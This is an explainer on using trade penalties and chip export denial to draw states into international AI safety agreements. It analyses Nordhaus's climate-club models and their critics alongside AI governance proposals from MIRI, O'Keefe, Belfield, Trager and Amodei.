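# Trade penalties on non-members as a way to recruit states to an AI agreement

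## How a penalty on outsiders is meant to bring them in

A trade penalty on non-members makes it costly for states to stay outside an international agreement. Members may tax or ban what an outsider sells to them, or refuse to sell the outsider something it needs. Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out chemicals harmful to the ozone layer, members stopped trading those chemicals with states that had not joined. The economist William Nordhaus later modelled a climate "club" whose members would put a tariff on all imports from outsiders. More recently, several writers have proposed similar penalties for artificial intelligence (AI).

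An AI agreement commits states to binding limits or safety rules for advanced AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose systems. Most such agreements exist only as proposals. Every proposal has the problem that some states will probably refuse to join and can benefit considerably from staying out.

### What a state gains by staying out

Suppose twenty states agree that every developer of a very capable AI model must test it for dangerous abilities, such as giving useful help to someone making a biological weapon, and must hold back any model that fails. The tests take months and cost money. A twenty-first state stays out. Its people are also safer when the tests keep a dangerous model off the market, and the members can't exclude them from that benefit. But its companies skip the tests, release their models earlier and charge less, and some customers in the member states switch to them.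 Economists call this free-riding, which means benefiting from others' restraint without sharing the burden.

Free-riding can also put other states off joining. The MIRI Technical Governance Team, a research group that has drafted an agreement to halt the development of superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human), expects companies that lose business because of free-riding to lobby their own governments against membership. The group adds that members must monitor every outsider, even harmless ones, and that this burden is heaviest early on, when there are many outsiders and few members to share the work. O'Keefe (2024), in *Chips for Peace*, a proposal for the United States and its allies to lead an AI agreement, worries that governments may loosen their AI laws to attract capital and talent. If enough of them do, they all end up with weaker rules than they would have chosen together.

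Some outsiders free-ride without meaning to, because they think the danger from AI is small and see the rules as only a burden. A penalty can still work on these governments, since losing a market or a supply of chips hurts them whatever they believe about the risk. Members can impose this loss by withholding trade, even though they cannot keep outsiders from benefiting from the safety that their caution produces.

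### Import penalties and export denial

An import penalty is a tariff or ban on what a non-member sells to members. Export denial is a refusal to sell or provide something to a non-member. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) suggests that states could use both. They could restrict imports of AI from countries that an international body has not certified, and they could make access to AI technology or computing power conditional on taking part in an international regime. The paper compares the import restrictions to aviation, where states close their airspace to flights from jurisdictions not certified by the International Civil Aviation Organization, a United Nations agency. The MIRI group's draft also combines the two measures. It would ban imports of outsiders' AI services and deny outsiders chips and chip-making equipment.

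The two kinds of penalty hurt different outsiders. A ban on a country's AI services has little effect if the country sells none, although a tariff on all its goods might hurt it badly. Export denial hurts an outsider only if it wants something that members control and cannot easily get it elsewhere.

Import bans and export denial also divide opinion inside the member states in opposite ways. An import ban raises prices for buyers at home but pleases the companies that compete with the banned product. Export denial takes sales away from the members' exporters, who are often large and well connected. A government that finds it easy to start an import ban may therefore find export denial hard to keep up.

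### Who holds the AI supply chain

The effect of export denial depends on which states control what an AI developer needs. One company designs an advanced chip, a specialized processor for training and running the most capable models. Another company fabricates it, using lithography machines that print circuit patterns onto silicon with light. High-bandwidth memory beside the processor supplies data fast enough to keep it running. The finished chips go into data centers, whose owners often rent out access to the chips over the internet as cloud computing. Training produces model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough chips can run the model.

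| Link in the chain | Where most of it is |
|---|---|
| Chip design | United States, above all Nvidia |
| Fabrication | Taiwan, almost all of it at TSMC |
| Extreme ultraviolet lithography machines | Netherlands, where ASML is the only maker |
| High-bandwidth memory | South Korea (SK Hynix, Samsung) and the United States (Micron) |
| Cloud computing | United States (Amazon, Microsoft, Google) |
| Model weights | United States for most leading closed models; Chinese developers publish many open-weight models |

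The MIRI group describes the hardware links in these terms, and O'Keefe describes the cloud providers and the leading American developers the same way. In 2024 O'Keefe put TSMC's share of advanced AI chips at 90 percent, and the share of the whole chain's value held by the United States and its democratic allies in Asia and Europe at more than 90 percent. Those figures are more than two years old, and China is trying to reproduce every step. The MIRI group calls its progress slow, and US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November 2026 that Chinese chipmakers were "probably many years behind", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Bessent represents a government that restricts chip sales to China, so he has an incentive to say this.

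Some links are much easier to deny than others. ASML has no competitor in extreme ultraviolet machines, so the Dutch government can close that link by itself, and an agreement without the Netherlands would have a large gap. Chips wear out and go out of date, so an outsider's stock shrinks once it can buy no more, as the MIRI group notes. Cloud access can be cut off quickly, but it is also a way around a ban on chip sales, because a company that cannot buy chips may rent them in a third country. In November 2026 the US Commerce Department moved to restrict the advanced chips in overseas data centers where Chinese companies rent computing power. Weights are the hardest to deny, because once a developer publishes an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, nobody can take it back.

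### Recruiting, slowing and protecting

Governments can have different aims in imposing a trade penalty on a non-member. They may want to recruit it, which means getting it to join the agreement or adopt its rules. They may want to slow it down, so that it builds dangerous systems later or never. Or they may want to protect their own companies from competitors that skip the safety rules. Politicians tend to confuse these aims, and a penalty that achieves one can easily fail at another.

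An import ban on untested AI services, for example, protects the members' companies in their home markets from the first day, whether or not the outsider ever joins. But it will hardly slow an outsider with a big market of its own, and it doesn't protect the members' companies in third countries, where the outsider's cheaper services remain on sale.

American chip restrictions on China also show how a penalty could slow a country without recruiting it. The best AI chip that China could buy under license in November 2026 was Nvidia's second-tier H200. Bessent reported few Chinese orders even for that, as China tries to build up its own chip industry. If China really is many years behind, the restrictions are slowing it. They have done nothing to recruit it so far, and hardly could have, since there is no AI agreement that China could join in exchange for better chips. China will also give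 up less for American chips later as it makes more of its own.

The aims can also conflict in the design of a penalty. To recruit an outsider, members must promise to lift the penalty when it joins, and the outsider must believe them. A government that wants to slow a rival will not want to make that promise, because membership would give the rival the chips it had gone without. O'Keefe sees a related danger in sharing the benefits of AI with new members, since a state could join, collect chips and model weights, and then break the rules. Companies that enjoy protection also have a reason to dislike recruitment, because each new member brings competitors back into their market.

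A threat of exclusion that works perfectly does not appear in trade statistics, because the outsider joins before anyone imposes the penalty. If trade with an outsider falls for years, the penalty may be slowing that state down while failing to recruit it.

### When an outsider joins

A simple rule helps to keep these considerations in order. It is this reference's own simplification, and none of the works named above contains it. An outsider joins when

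B + q(1 − s)L > C

where

- B is the benefit of membership itself, such as access to the members' computing centers. It leaves out the safety that the state would enjoy anyway.
- q is the chance, as the outsider judges it, that members will apply the penalty and keep it in place.
- L is the full loss the penalty would cause if the outsider had no way around it.
- s is the share of that loss the outsider can avoid through substitutes, such as other suppliers, other customers or home-made chips.
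- C is the cost of obeying the rules, including the business its companies would have won by ignoring them.

Let B be 10, L 100 and C 40, in any unit of money, and let q be 0.5. With no penalty, the outsider compares a benefit of 10 with a cost of 40 and stays out. If it faces the penalty and can avoid 30 percent of the loss, the expected loss is 0.5 × 0.7 × 100 = 35, the left side is 45, and the state joins. If it can avoid half the loss, the expected loss falls to 25, the left side is 35, and the state stays out. The decision changes at s = 0.4, where both sides equal 40.

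So a fairly small change in the supply of substitutes can reverse the result even if the members keep the same policy. Once the outsider can avoid 70 percent of the loss, even a certain threat (q = 1) is not enough, because the left side only reaches 40. The members could instead offer a larger benefit. With half the loss avoidable and q at 0.5, raising B from 10 to 16 brings the left side to 41, and the state joins. But unlike a threat, which costs the members money mainly when it fails, this benefit costs them money when the policy succeeds.

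The rule treats a government as a single actor making one calculation, but the ministry that wants chips may not be the one that decides on treaties. It also ignores anger at coercion. It assumes s is fixed, although a long penalty gives the outsider time and reason to develop substitutes. B may also depend on who wrote the rules. Ho and colleagues warn that a club of like-minded countries can make decisions more easily but may find it harder to enlist others later.

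### When members apply the penalty

The members apply the penalty only if its value to them exceeds their lost sales plus the harm they expect from retaliation. (For an import penalty, the loss is more expensive or unavailable imports instead of lost sales.) Suppose the penalty is worth 30 to the members and costs them 15 in sales, and they expect retaliation to cost another 10. They apply it because 30 exceeds their total expected loss of 25. If the outsider can credibly threaten retaliation that would cost them 20, the total rises to 35 and they don't apply the penalty.

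An outsider can make this calculation as well as the members can, and its estimate of the result determines q. It can escape a penalty by finding substitutes, which raises s, or by making retaliation look expensive to the members, which lowers q. In the example where the state could avoid only 30 percent of the loss, if q falls from 0.5 to 0.4, the left side drops from 45 to 38 and the state stays out.

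Once an outsider has refused to join, the threat of a penalty has failed, at least for the moment, and carrying it out costs money. Members may still impose the penalty in the hope that the outsider will reconsider, or to show other states that they mean what they say. If they also want to slow the outsider or protect their own companies, they have a reason to impose it even without that hope. Those aims can therefore make the threat more believable, even though they get in the way of recruitment.

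### AI agreements in force in December 2026

No AI agreement in force in December 2026 penalizes the trade of non-members. The closest to a broad binding treaty is the Council of Europe's convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law, which has not taken effect. As of late October 2026, the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* lists 21 signatories, including the United States, and one ratification, by the European Union in May. According to BABL AI's *Council of Europe Opens Historic AI and Human Rights Treaty for Signatures*, the convention needs five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe members, followed by a three-month wait. It therefore cannot take effect before February 2027.

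The European Union's AI Act is binding law across its member states. It applies to companies that sell or use AI systems in the Union, wherever those companies are based, but it does not penalize a foreign country for declining to adopt similar rules.

Pax Silica, an American-led initiative on the supply chains behind AI, looks more like a club. ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica’s Evolution* (2026) counts 25 signatories by August 2026. But its purpose is secure supply, and it sets no binding safety rules for AI. The declaration that ten of its governments signed in San Francisco on November 15 creates no new tariffs, trade bans or treaty obligations, according to Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026). Partners may get better access to American technology, which would count towards B in the rule above. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) found in March that the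 initiative had not yet attached any licensing requirements to that access.

The United States and China have only an understanding between their leaders. After meeting Xi Jinping in Shenzhen on November 19, Donald Trump said that both favored at least "minimum guardrails" for AI. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that the two leaders had not discussed what "minimum" meant.

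## The economic case: Nordhaus's climate club

The economic case for penalizing non-members comes mostly from climate policy. The best-known version is Nordhaus's *Climate Clubs* (2015), which proposes a club whose members agree on a minimum price for emitting a ton of carbon dioxide, for example $25. Each member can reach that price with a tax, a market in emission permits or both. All members charge the same tariff, perhaps 2 percent, on everything they import from countries outside the club.

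### Why countries do too little alone

Nordhaus assumes that each government looks only at its own country's income, and that climate damage falls on countries in proportion to their output. Write γ for the damage that one more ton of carbon dioxide does to the whole world, and θ for a country's share of world output. The country itself then suffers θγ from each ton it emits. It will cut emissions as long as the next ton costs less than that to avoid, so the carbon price it sets for itself is

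own carbon price = θ × γ

Suppose the world consists of ten equally large countries and a ton of emissions does $25 of damage. Each country has a tenth of world output, so it sets a carbon price of $2.50, a tenth of the right level, and ignores the $22.50 of damage that a ton does to the other nine. If countries differ in size, the average price is the damage per ton multiplied by the sum of their squared shares of world output. In the real world that sum is about 0.12, which gives an average price of $3 instead of $25.

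A treaty without penalties helps only a little. When two countries cooperate, each takes the damage to the other into account, and both gain. But each additional member raises the carbon price further above what a country would choose alone, so a member saves more by leaving and still benefits from the others' cuts. Nordhaus finds that when countries are identical, only groups of two or three are stable. The ten countries in the example would form five pairs with a carbon price of $5. When he put the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, into his full model as a club without trade penalties, it collapsed in every simulation.

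### One tariff on all goods

Most scholars who had proposed climate tariffs wanted to charge each import for the carbon emitted in making it. Nordhaus thinks such duties are complicated to design and do little to persuade countries to join. For instance, coal-fired power stations are a major source of American emissions, but the United States exports less than 1 percent of its electricity, so a duty on carbon content would barely affect them. A tariff on all goods is simpler and affects every exporter. Nordhaus justifies it by arguing that all of a non-member's emissions harm other countries, including those from things it never exports.

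Nordhaus designed the tariff to be all-or-nothing, so a country that only partly meets the carbon price still pays the full tariff. Because the penalty is on trade, members can punish an outsider without emitting more themselves, which would hurt them too. Nordhaus concedes that the tariff conflicts with current trade rules and proposes that governments amend them.

### Who joins, and at what price

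To see whether such a club would grow, Nordhaus built a single-period model of 15 regions using data for 2011. Some regions are single countries, such as the United States and India, and others are groups of countries, such as tropical Africa. He tested 44 versions of the club, combining four carbon prices, from $12.50 to $100 a ton, with 11 tariffs, from zero to 10 percent. In each version, he set the carbon price equal to the worldwide damage from a ton of emissions.

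He then looked for a stable coalition, a membership that no state or group of states would gain by changing. The computer starts with a set of members, picks a group of regions at random and switches each of them in or out of the club. If every region in that group is better off, the new membership replaces the old one. The search stops when the computer can find no group that gains by switching. It reached a stable coalition in 38 of the 44 versions and cycled among clubs of similar size in the other six.

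Nordhaus works through the US decision on whether to join at a carbon price of $25 a ton, assuming that the other high-income countries have joined. The figures are in billions of dollars a year.

| | Cost of cutting emissions | Climate damage avoided | Effect on trade | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tariff, US joins | −11.9 | 10.7 | 0 | −1.2 |
| No tariff, US stays out | −0.3 | 7.3 | 0 | 7.0 |
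| 4% tariff, US joins | −11.9 | 10.7 | 36.7 | 35.5 |
| 4% tariff, US stays out | −0.3 | 7.3 | −15.6 | −8.6 |

Without a tariff, joining costs the United States $8.2 billion a year, the difference between 7.0 and −1.2. It would pay much more for its own emissions cuts but avoid only a little more climate damage, because it benefits from other countries' cuts either way. With a 4 percent tariff, joining leaves it $44.1 billion better off than staying out.

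The tariff therefore makes joining worth $52.3 billion more to the United States, but only $15.6 billion of this is the penalty it avoids. The other $36.7 billion comes from charging the tariff to countries still outside, a gain that shrinks as they join and disappears once none are left. In this example, the penalty alone would be enough to make joining worthwhile, because $15.6 billion is more than $8.2 billion.

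Across all the versions, no region joins without a tariff. With one, participation depends heavily on the carbon price.

| Carbon price per ton | Cut in emissions if all join | Who joins |
|---|---|---|
| $12.50 | 9% | Everyone, at tariffs of about 2% or more |
| $25 | 18% | Everyone, at about 2% or more; six regions stay out at 1% |
| $50 | 36% | Nearly everyone, at 5% or more; two regions stay out at 6% |
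| $100 | 72% | Some regions stay out even at 10% |

The regions most willing to join are those that trade a lot and emit little per dollar of output. Canada is a member in 88 percent of the versions with a tariff, India in 53 percent and South Africa in 45 percent.

The club fails at a carbon price of $100 because the cost of membership grows much faster than the price. Emission cuts double whenever the price doubles, so the cost of making them roughly quadruples. A member therefore pays about sixteen times as much at $100 as at $25, while a given tariff hurts outsiders no more than before. If the American figures scale in this way, joining would cost the United States about $130 billion a year before any effect on trade, and the $52.3 billion from a 4 percent tariff would offset less than half of that. Most countries would rather pay the tariff, which leaves few members to charge it. At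 medium tariffs, aiming for $100 produces a lower average carbon price worldwide than aiming for $50.

Nordhaus calls his results an extended example, not a specific proposal, and he warns that the club could damage an open trading system that took decades to negotiate. He also leaves open whether the club could survive carbon prices that rise over time, which his single-period model cannot show. He published a dynamic version of the model in 2021.

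### Why the tariff pays those who charge it

Most sanctions hurt the country that imposes them. In Nordhaus's example, if Europe restricts Russian energy companies, Europeans pay more for energy. But a small tariff can benefit an importing country that is large enough to affect world prices. Its people buy less of the foreign good, so foreign sellers lower their price, and the country gets more imports for the same amount of exports. This is called the terms-of-trade gain. *Boon or Bane?* (Hagen and Schneider, 2017) traces the idea to a 1906 article.

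Suppose, for example, that the members of a club import 1,000 machines a year at $100 each, then put a $4 tariff on each machine. The foreign sellers absorb half the tariff, so they receive $98 per machine and the buyers pay $102. Imports fall to 980. The members' governments collect $3,920, and their buyers lose $1,980, nearly all of it from paying an extra $2 for each machine they still buy. The club gains $1,940 overall. The foreign sellers lose $1,980, so the world has a net loss of $40.

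Hagen and Schneider explain that the gain from lower prices grows in proportion to the tariff (if supply and demand are straight lines), but the waste from lost trade grows with the square of the tariff. A tariff therefore benefits the country imposing it only if it is low enough.

Members of Nordhaus's club would make money from the tariff even if it never recruited anyone, so outsiders have little reason to think the threat is a bluff. Each new member would reduce the others' tariff income, but they would benefit from its emission cuts.

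### What happens when outsiders hit back

Nordhaus makes the big assumption that outsiders accept the tariff without retaliating, and his amended trade rules would forbid them to retaliate. Suppose the club's members also sell 1,000 machines to the outsiders, who respond with the same $4 tariff. Each side gains $1,940 from its own tariff and loses $1,980 from the other's. Both end up $40 worse off, so the members lose money by charging the tariff.

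Farrokhi and Lashkaripour (2025), in *Can Trade Policy Mitigate Climate Change?*, allow for retaliation. Their model covers 19 countries and regions and 18 industries, using data for 2014. They begin with a world without a club, in which every government sets the carbon tax and border taxes that suit it best. The domestic carbon taxes cut world emissions by 5.4 percent, and the border taxes cut them by a further 1.3 percent. A carbon tax that took account of everyone's damage would cut them by a further 37.6 percent. Border taxes therefore achieve only 3.4 percent of what cooperation could add.

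They give several reasons for this poor result. A border tax based on a foreign industry's average emissions gives no single factory a reason to cut its emissions, although the European Union's actual charge may partly avoid this problem by measuring individual producers. Most emissions also come from industries that trade little across borders. Border taxes also reduce demand for fuel, which lowers its price and leads countries such as Russia and Saudi Arabia to burn more of it.

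Farrokhi and Lashkaripour then use border taxes as a threat. A group of founders commits to a carbon price, to free trade among members, and to whatever border taxes on outsiders benefit the members most. Every other country decides whether to join. Each country that stays out sets its border taxes on members to benefit itself most. Farrokhi and Lashkaripour set the carbon price at the highest level at which every country still joins.

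If the European Union founds the club alone, it can set a carbon price of up to $36 a ton, and world emissions fall by 13.4 percent. If the United States is also a founder, the price can rise to $53 and emissions fall by 18.6 percent. With China as a third founder, the price can reach $89 and emissions fall by 28.0 percent, about two-thirds of the 41.0 percent that ideal carbon taxes would achieve. Every country joins in all three cases, so the club never imposes its trade penalties.

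When the European Union and the United States start the club, countries that trade heavily with them, such as Canada and Turkey, join at once. Each new member increases the penalty for countries still outside, which leads more of them to join. China joins in the fifth round of the calculation and India in the sixth.

### Models in which the club falls apart

Hagen and Schneider also allow retaliation and reach a much gloomier result. They use the same 15 regions as Nordhaus and let outsiders answer with a tariff at the same rate as the club's. A simplified version of their model, with N equal countries, shows where the trouble comes from. Suppose k of them are in the club, and one member is thinking of leaving. If it stays, it has a tariff war with the N − k outsiders. If it leaves, it has one with the k − 1 remaining members. Let w be what a country loses from a tariff war with one other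 country ($40 in the machine example). Tariffs and retaliation then change the value of staying by

(k − 1)w − (N − k)w = (2k − N − 1)w

This is positive only if k is greater than (N + 1)/2, because tariffs give a country a reason to be on the bigger side. With 15 equal countries, tariffs strengthen a club of nine or more, make no difference to a club of eight, and weaken a smaller one.

The full model, with realistic regions, behaves in much the same way. At a carbon price of $25 a ton and a 2 percent tariff, Nordhaus estimated that the United States would gain $23 billion a year by starting a club alone. Hagen and Schneider, who include retaliation, estimate that it would lose roughly $10 billion, and that China would lose about $30 billion by doing the same. Once every region is in, none of the four largest economies would gain by leaving. But a world with no club is also stable, and nothing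 in the model moves countries between the two.

In Hagen and Schneider's model, the smallest club that could survive retaliation had well over half of world output. For most of the prices and tariffs they tried, a club that was stable without tariffs would break up if it introduced them. When a ton of emissions does $50 of damage, for example, a club with 32 percent of world output is stable without a tariff, but no club survives if it charges a 1 percent tariff and outsiders retaliate. *Trade sanctions can harm cooperation on climate protection*, their later summary of the published results, adds that a successful club needs both Europe and the United States.

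In Farrokhi and Lashkaripour's model, the European Union alone, with about a quarter of world output, can start a worldwide club, probably mainly because it cannot quit. They assume that the founders keep their commitments through the early rounds, when most of the world is still retaliating. They check only that the founders end up better off than they are today, not whether a founder would do still better by letting someone else go first. Hagen and Schneider, by contrast, let every member leave as soon as it would be better off outside. Farrokhi and Lashkaripour's penalties are also larger, at about 17 percent on a typical product, while Hagen and Schneider consider none above 10 percent.

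The models also differ in how outsiders may retaliate. *The Strategic Value of Carbon Tariffs* (Böhringer, Carbone and Rutherford, 2016) found that duties on carbon content were a credible and effective threat even against outsiders that could retaliate. In the working paper behind it, China and Russia cut their emissions to avoid the duties, while other outsiders retaliated. But those outsiders could tax only goods whose production causes high emissions, and only enough to raise the same revenue as the duties against them.

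The result changed when outsiders could put tariffs on all imports. After Donald Trump announced in June 2017 that the United States would leave the Paris climate agreement, Böhringer and Rutherford modelled a tariff war between the United States, Europe and China in *Paris After Trump*. The war might cost the United States more than keeping its climate promises would. But the threat fails because China, one of the countries making it, depends most on trade and would do better to let the United States leave than to fight.

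Retaliation can also help a club that is already large. Bourany (2025), in *The Optimal Design of Climate Agreements*, looks for the combination of carbon price, tariff and membership that would most benefit the world. If outsiders do not retaliate, the best club has a carbon price of $110 and a tariff of 50 percent, and leaves out Russia, Saudi Arabia, Iran, Nigeria and a few former Soviet states. If the carbon price is high and the tariff moderate, retaliation makes members more likely to leave. But a large enough club can threaten to escalate the trade war until everyone joins.

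In Bourany's model, oil producers stay out because they would lose much more from a carbon price than from a general tariff. Even a very high tariff can't take away more than a country gains from trade. A special tariff on oil and gas does bring them in, because they depend on those exports. So penalizing something the outsider depends on may matter more than covering all trade.

### From carbon to AI

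Free-riding works in much the same way for AI, but the countries in Nordhaus's model are not rivals, and what one spends on cutting emissions does not depend on whether others cut theirs. A country that restrains its AI developers alone may lose customers and military advantage to a rival, but it loses much less if the rival does the same. A country's losses from joining an AI agreement therefore depend on who has already joined, and they could fall sharply once its main competitor has.

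A small group could also achieve more in AI than in climate policy. The United States and China produced 44 percent of the world's carbon dioxide emissions in Farrokhi and Lashkaripour's data, so an agreement between them would leave more than half of emissions uncovered, but they have most of the leading AI developers. If they could keep an agreement without penalties, as pairs do in Nordhaus's simplest model, an AI agreement might need penalties mainly for countries that could catch up later or host developers escaping the rules. But the countries in that model are identical and don't compete militarily, so it is a poor guide to how the United States and China would behave.

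In Nordhaus's model, every ton emitted does the same damage, so a club that covers most emissions gets most of the benefit. With AI, one dangerous system built outside the agreement might cancel the benefit of everyone else's caution. Nordhaus did not model catastrophic thresholds, but he expected them to change the problem. If a single departure would cause the catastrophe, no country wants to be the one that leaves. But many combinations of countries could prevent it, so groups might keep moving in and out to shift the burden to others. And a government that does not believe in the danger would not stay for fear of causing a catastrophe.

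The failure at $100 a ton suggests that trade penalties may be too weak to support the most ambitious AI proposals. Some months of safety testing are perhaps comparable to the $25 carbon price, and a modest penalty could outweigh them. But to halt the development of superintelligence, a government would have to give up whatever wealth and power it expects from the technology. If it expects enough, no tariff will persuade it to join, because the most it can lose is its gains from trade.

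Nordhaus also keeps his club simple in ways that may be hard to copy in an AI agreement. Members agree on one number, the carbon price, and make no payments to each other. He leaves payments out because members could fight over them endlessly. Suppose three countries share a gain of 300 equally, and any two of them can change the terms. Two can give themselves 110 each and leave the third with 80, and the third can then offer one of them a better deal. AI safety rules have many parts, and proposals such as O'Keefe's would share chips and other benefits with new members, which gives members plenty to fight over. A single limit on the computing power used to train a model would be closer to Nordhaus's one number.

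A general tariff on outsiders would benefit the members of an AI agreement just as it benefits those of a climate club, because the terms-of-trade gain does not depend on carbon. It would also carry the same risk of retaliation. Europe, the United States, Japan and Canada together had 59 percent of world output in Hagen and Schneider's data for 2011, and China's share has grown since. An AI alliance of these countries might be just large enough to withstand a tariff war, but it would almost certainly be too small if either Europe or the United States stayed out.

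Most AI proposals instead rely on bans and export denial, which bring in no money. If the members in the machine example banned the machines, they would collect no tariff and would go without the machines. Members that refuse to sell chips lose the profit on those sales. The loss is small while chips are so scarce that another customer will take them at the same price, but it grows once supply catches up. A tax on chips sold to outsiders would be closer to Nordhaus's tariff, since buyers with no other supplier would have to pay part of it. Farrokhi and Lashkaripour's penalties include export taxes for this reason. But outsiders could still buy the chips, which defeats the purpose if members fear what outsiders will build with them.

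Members of Nordhaus's club would impose tariffs on non-members for the money alone, provided that nobody retaliates. States that withhold chips would instead lose money every year. An outsider that doubts they will keep accepting that loss can refuse to join and wait for chip exporters to lobby for permission to sell to it again.

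## Proposals to withhold chips and models from states outside an AI agreement

Most published designs for an AI agreement would withhold chips from outsiders despite the lost sales, because their authors worry more about what outsiders could build. They disagree about which countries should found the agreement. Several authors would start with the United States and its allies and keep chips from China, at least at first. The MIRI group thinks China has to be a founder, and would keep chips from any state that refuses to follow the United States and China into the agreement.

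### Certifying countries

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes a design that could start with either group. An International AI Organization would inspect countries and certify those whose laws and regulators meet a common standard. National regulators would license large data centers and companies that train very large models. The data centers could rent computing power only to licensed developers. The scheme excludes military and intelligence systems.

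The organization would certify countries rather than companies partly to protect secrets. A government with a leading AI industry would worry that international inspectors would pass its companies' methods to a rival, so its own regulator would inspect the companies closely instead. A country too small or poor to run such a regulator could ask the organization to monitor its companies, which would make joining cheaper.

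Members' trade laws would allow imports of an AI product only if every country in its supply chain had a certificate. Members might apply the same rule to ordinary goods developed with the help of AI, though customs officers would struggle to trace AI's role in them. Member states would also refuse to sell chips, models and other AI products to uncertified countries. Trager and colleagues suggest copying a practice from existing export control groups, whose members agree not to undercut each other's refusals, so that a buyer refused by one member can't turn to another.

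Like Ho and colleagues, Trager and colleagues draw on aviation. The US Federal Aviation Administration checks whether other countries supervise their airlines to the international standard, and it can bar a failing country's airlines from operating in the United States. Countries also get help meeting the standard. After a 2016 audit found a serious safety concern in Kyrgyzstan, experts from several countries trained staff there and the problem was solved. Trager and colleagues concede that powerful states all want safe aircraft, but that their interests in AI regulation partly conflict. They expect some governments to treat inspections as a chance to learn what a rival's best companies can do.

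In the basic version of the scheme, each member decides for itself whether to restrict trade with outsiders. In the strong version, a country must write the import and export restrictions into its own law to get a certificate. A member that wanted to keep selling chips to a friendly country that has no certificate could do so under the basic version by not passing a ban. Under the strong version, it would lose its own certificate, and the other members would have to stop trading AI products with it. Members would then enforce the penalty by default and would need political effort to avoid it, so outsiders would have less reason to hope that the members will lose interest.

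The strong version is harder to launch than the basic one and could fail more suddenly. If the United States left, for example, a member that bought most of its AI services from American companies would have to choose between those companies and the other members. Some such members would probably leave too, which would make leaving more attractive for the rest. Trager and colleagues warn that the departure of a few key markets might lead to a series of exits like this, leaving only the basic version or no agreement at all.

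The proposals draw some support from a 2022 review of treaties by Hoffman and colleagues, which found that agreements enforced through trade and finance were the most likely to achieve their aims. This is weak evidence that the penalties themselves work, because governments may attach them mainly to agreements they already care about and would have kept anyway.

Two of the paper's twelve authors worked for Microsoft. The company's data centers would need licenses under the scheme, and its smaller competitors might find the rules harder to meet. The paper states that it does not necessarily represent the views of the authors' employers.

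### Starting with the allies

O'Keefe builds his proposed agreement, Chips for Peace, around the countries that control the chip supply chain. Members would commit to regulating their own most capable AI systems, sharing the benefits of safe ones with countries that would otherwise miss out, and stopping non-members from undermining the first two commitments. To stop non-members, they would restrict exports of chips and chip-making equipment, and later perhaps cloud computing and the weights of dangerous models. A member that broke the rules would risk expulsion, which would cut it off from the same hardware and software.

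Most states willing to accept all three commitments could join. The safety rules would cover only catastrophic risks, and each member would decide how to treat models that lack dangerous abilities. This keeps the burden of joining fairly low. O'Keefe, who discloses that he used to work at OpenAI, leaves open whether non-democracies could join.

He expects the arrangement to look at first like a new version of COCOM, the committee through which Western countries coordinated their export controls against the Soviet bloc. This is an awkward model for recruitment, because COCOM existed to hold the Soviet bloc back and its members weren't trying to get the Soviet Union to join.

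*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) covers only chips. An international agency would write safety standards and check whether countries meet them. Under a separate Secure Chips Agreement, members would export large quantities of the most advanced chips only to countries that pass. The agreement is modeled on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, whose members may sell nuclear material and processing equipment only to states that accept international safeguards. A country that fails could regain access by passing a later check.

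Only the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea would have to take part for this to work. The withheld chips make up less than 1 percent of all high-end chips, so most of the electronics trade would carry on. Belfield thinks these countries would have a reason to enforce the rule once they regulate AI at home, because they wouldn't want to supply a "compute haven", a country that attracts AI developers by not regulating them.

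Under Belfield's plan, members would deny chips to outside states only as the last step. They would first give every advanced chip an identity number and record who owns it, then audit the records, then require security features on the chips. One feature would let members check a chip's location by sending it a coded message and timing the response, since a chip smuggled to China would respond slightly later than one in Europe. Another would limit how fast chips can exchange data, so that nobody could link thousands of them to train a very large model. Members could sell these limited chips to countries they don't trust with ordinary ones, an option between full access and none that Nordhaus's all-or-nothing tariff deliberately excludes.

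Belfield admits that the agreement would encourage smuggling, domestic chip production and ways of training AI with less computing power. Big importers without strong AI rules, such as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, might resent losing access. Many countries already think the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty unfairly allows some states a dangerous technology and denies it to the rest, and they might see this agreement the same way.

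He also thinks China would probably stay outside because of its hostile relations with the United States, its anger at the existing chip restrictions and American fears of espionage. He points out that his agreement would at least offer China a way to get advanced chips, which American policy did not when he wrote. The United States has since licensed sales of the H200 chip to China without asking it to join an agreement.

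### A coalition of democracies

In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei asks more of members than O'Keefe or Belfield do. He wants democracies to form a coalition that shares chips and chip-making equipment freely among its members and denies them to adversaries. Members would coordinate their safety rules and defend each other with AI, and they would have to reject its use for repression. Amodei also recommends that governments require independent testing of the most capable models and have the power to block their release.

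The coalition would begin with democracies that already agree with each other. It would then admit countries that are "less naturally aligned" but willing to meet its standards in return for the benefits. Amodei hopes the whole world will eventually join. If it doesn't, he thinks the coalition would still leave democracies best placed to contain and outcompete repressive governments.

So the members would have a reason to withhold chips even if this never recruited anyone, which makes the threat credible. The offer of membership is less convincing, at least for China, whose government would have to give up methods of surveillance and control that it probably regards as essential to its survival. In the joining rule from the first section, this makes C, the cost of obeying the rules, very large. The left side of the rule can never exceed B + L, the benefit of membership plus the full loss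 from the penalty. If C is larger than that, China would not join even if the penalty were certain and inescapable. The coalition might still win over uncommitted countries if they can accept its political conditions.

Amodei has a commercial interest in this proposal, because Anthropic competes with Chinese AI developers, who will find it harder to catch up if they can't get chips. The proposal would also restrict Anthropic, whose own models would have to pass the compulsory tests. But a large company can usually bear the cost of testing more easily than a small competitor can, so the tests don't prove that the proposal is disinterested.

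In September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that developers must improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing risks can keep up. *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that the essay also urged Washington to keep powerful chips and the machines for making them out of China, act against smugglers, and stop Chinese companies from using data centers abroad. China's commerce ministry attacked the essay within two days.

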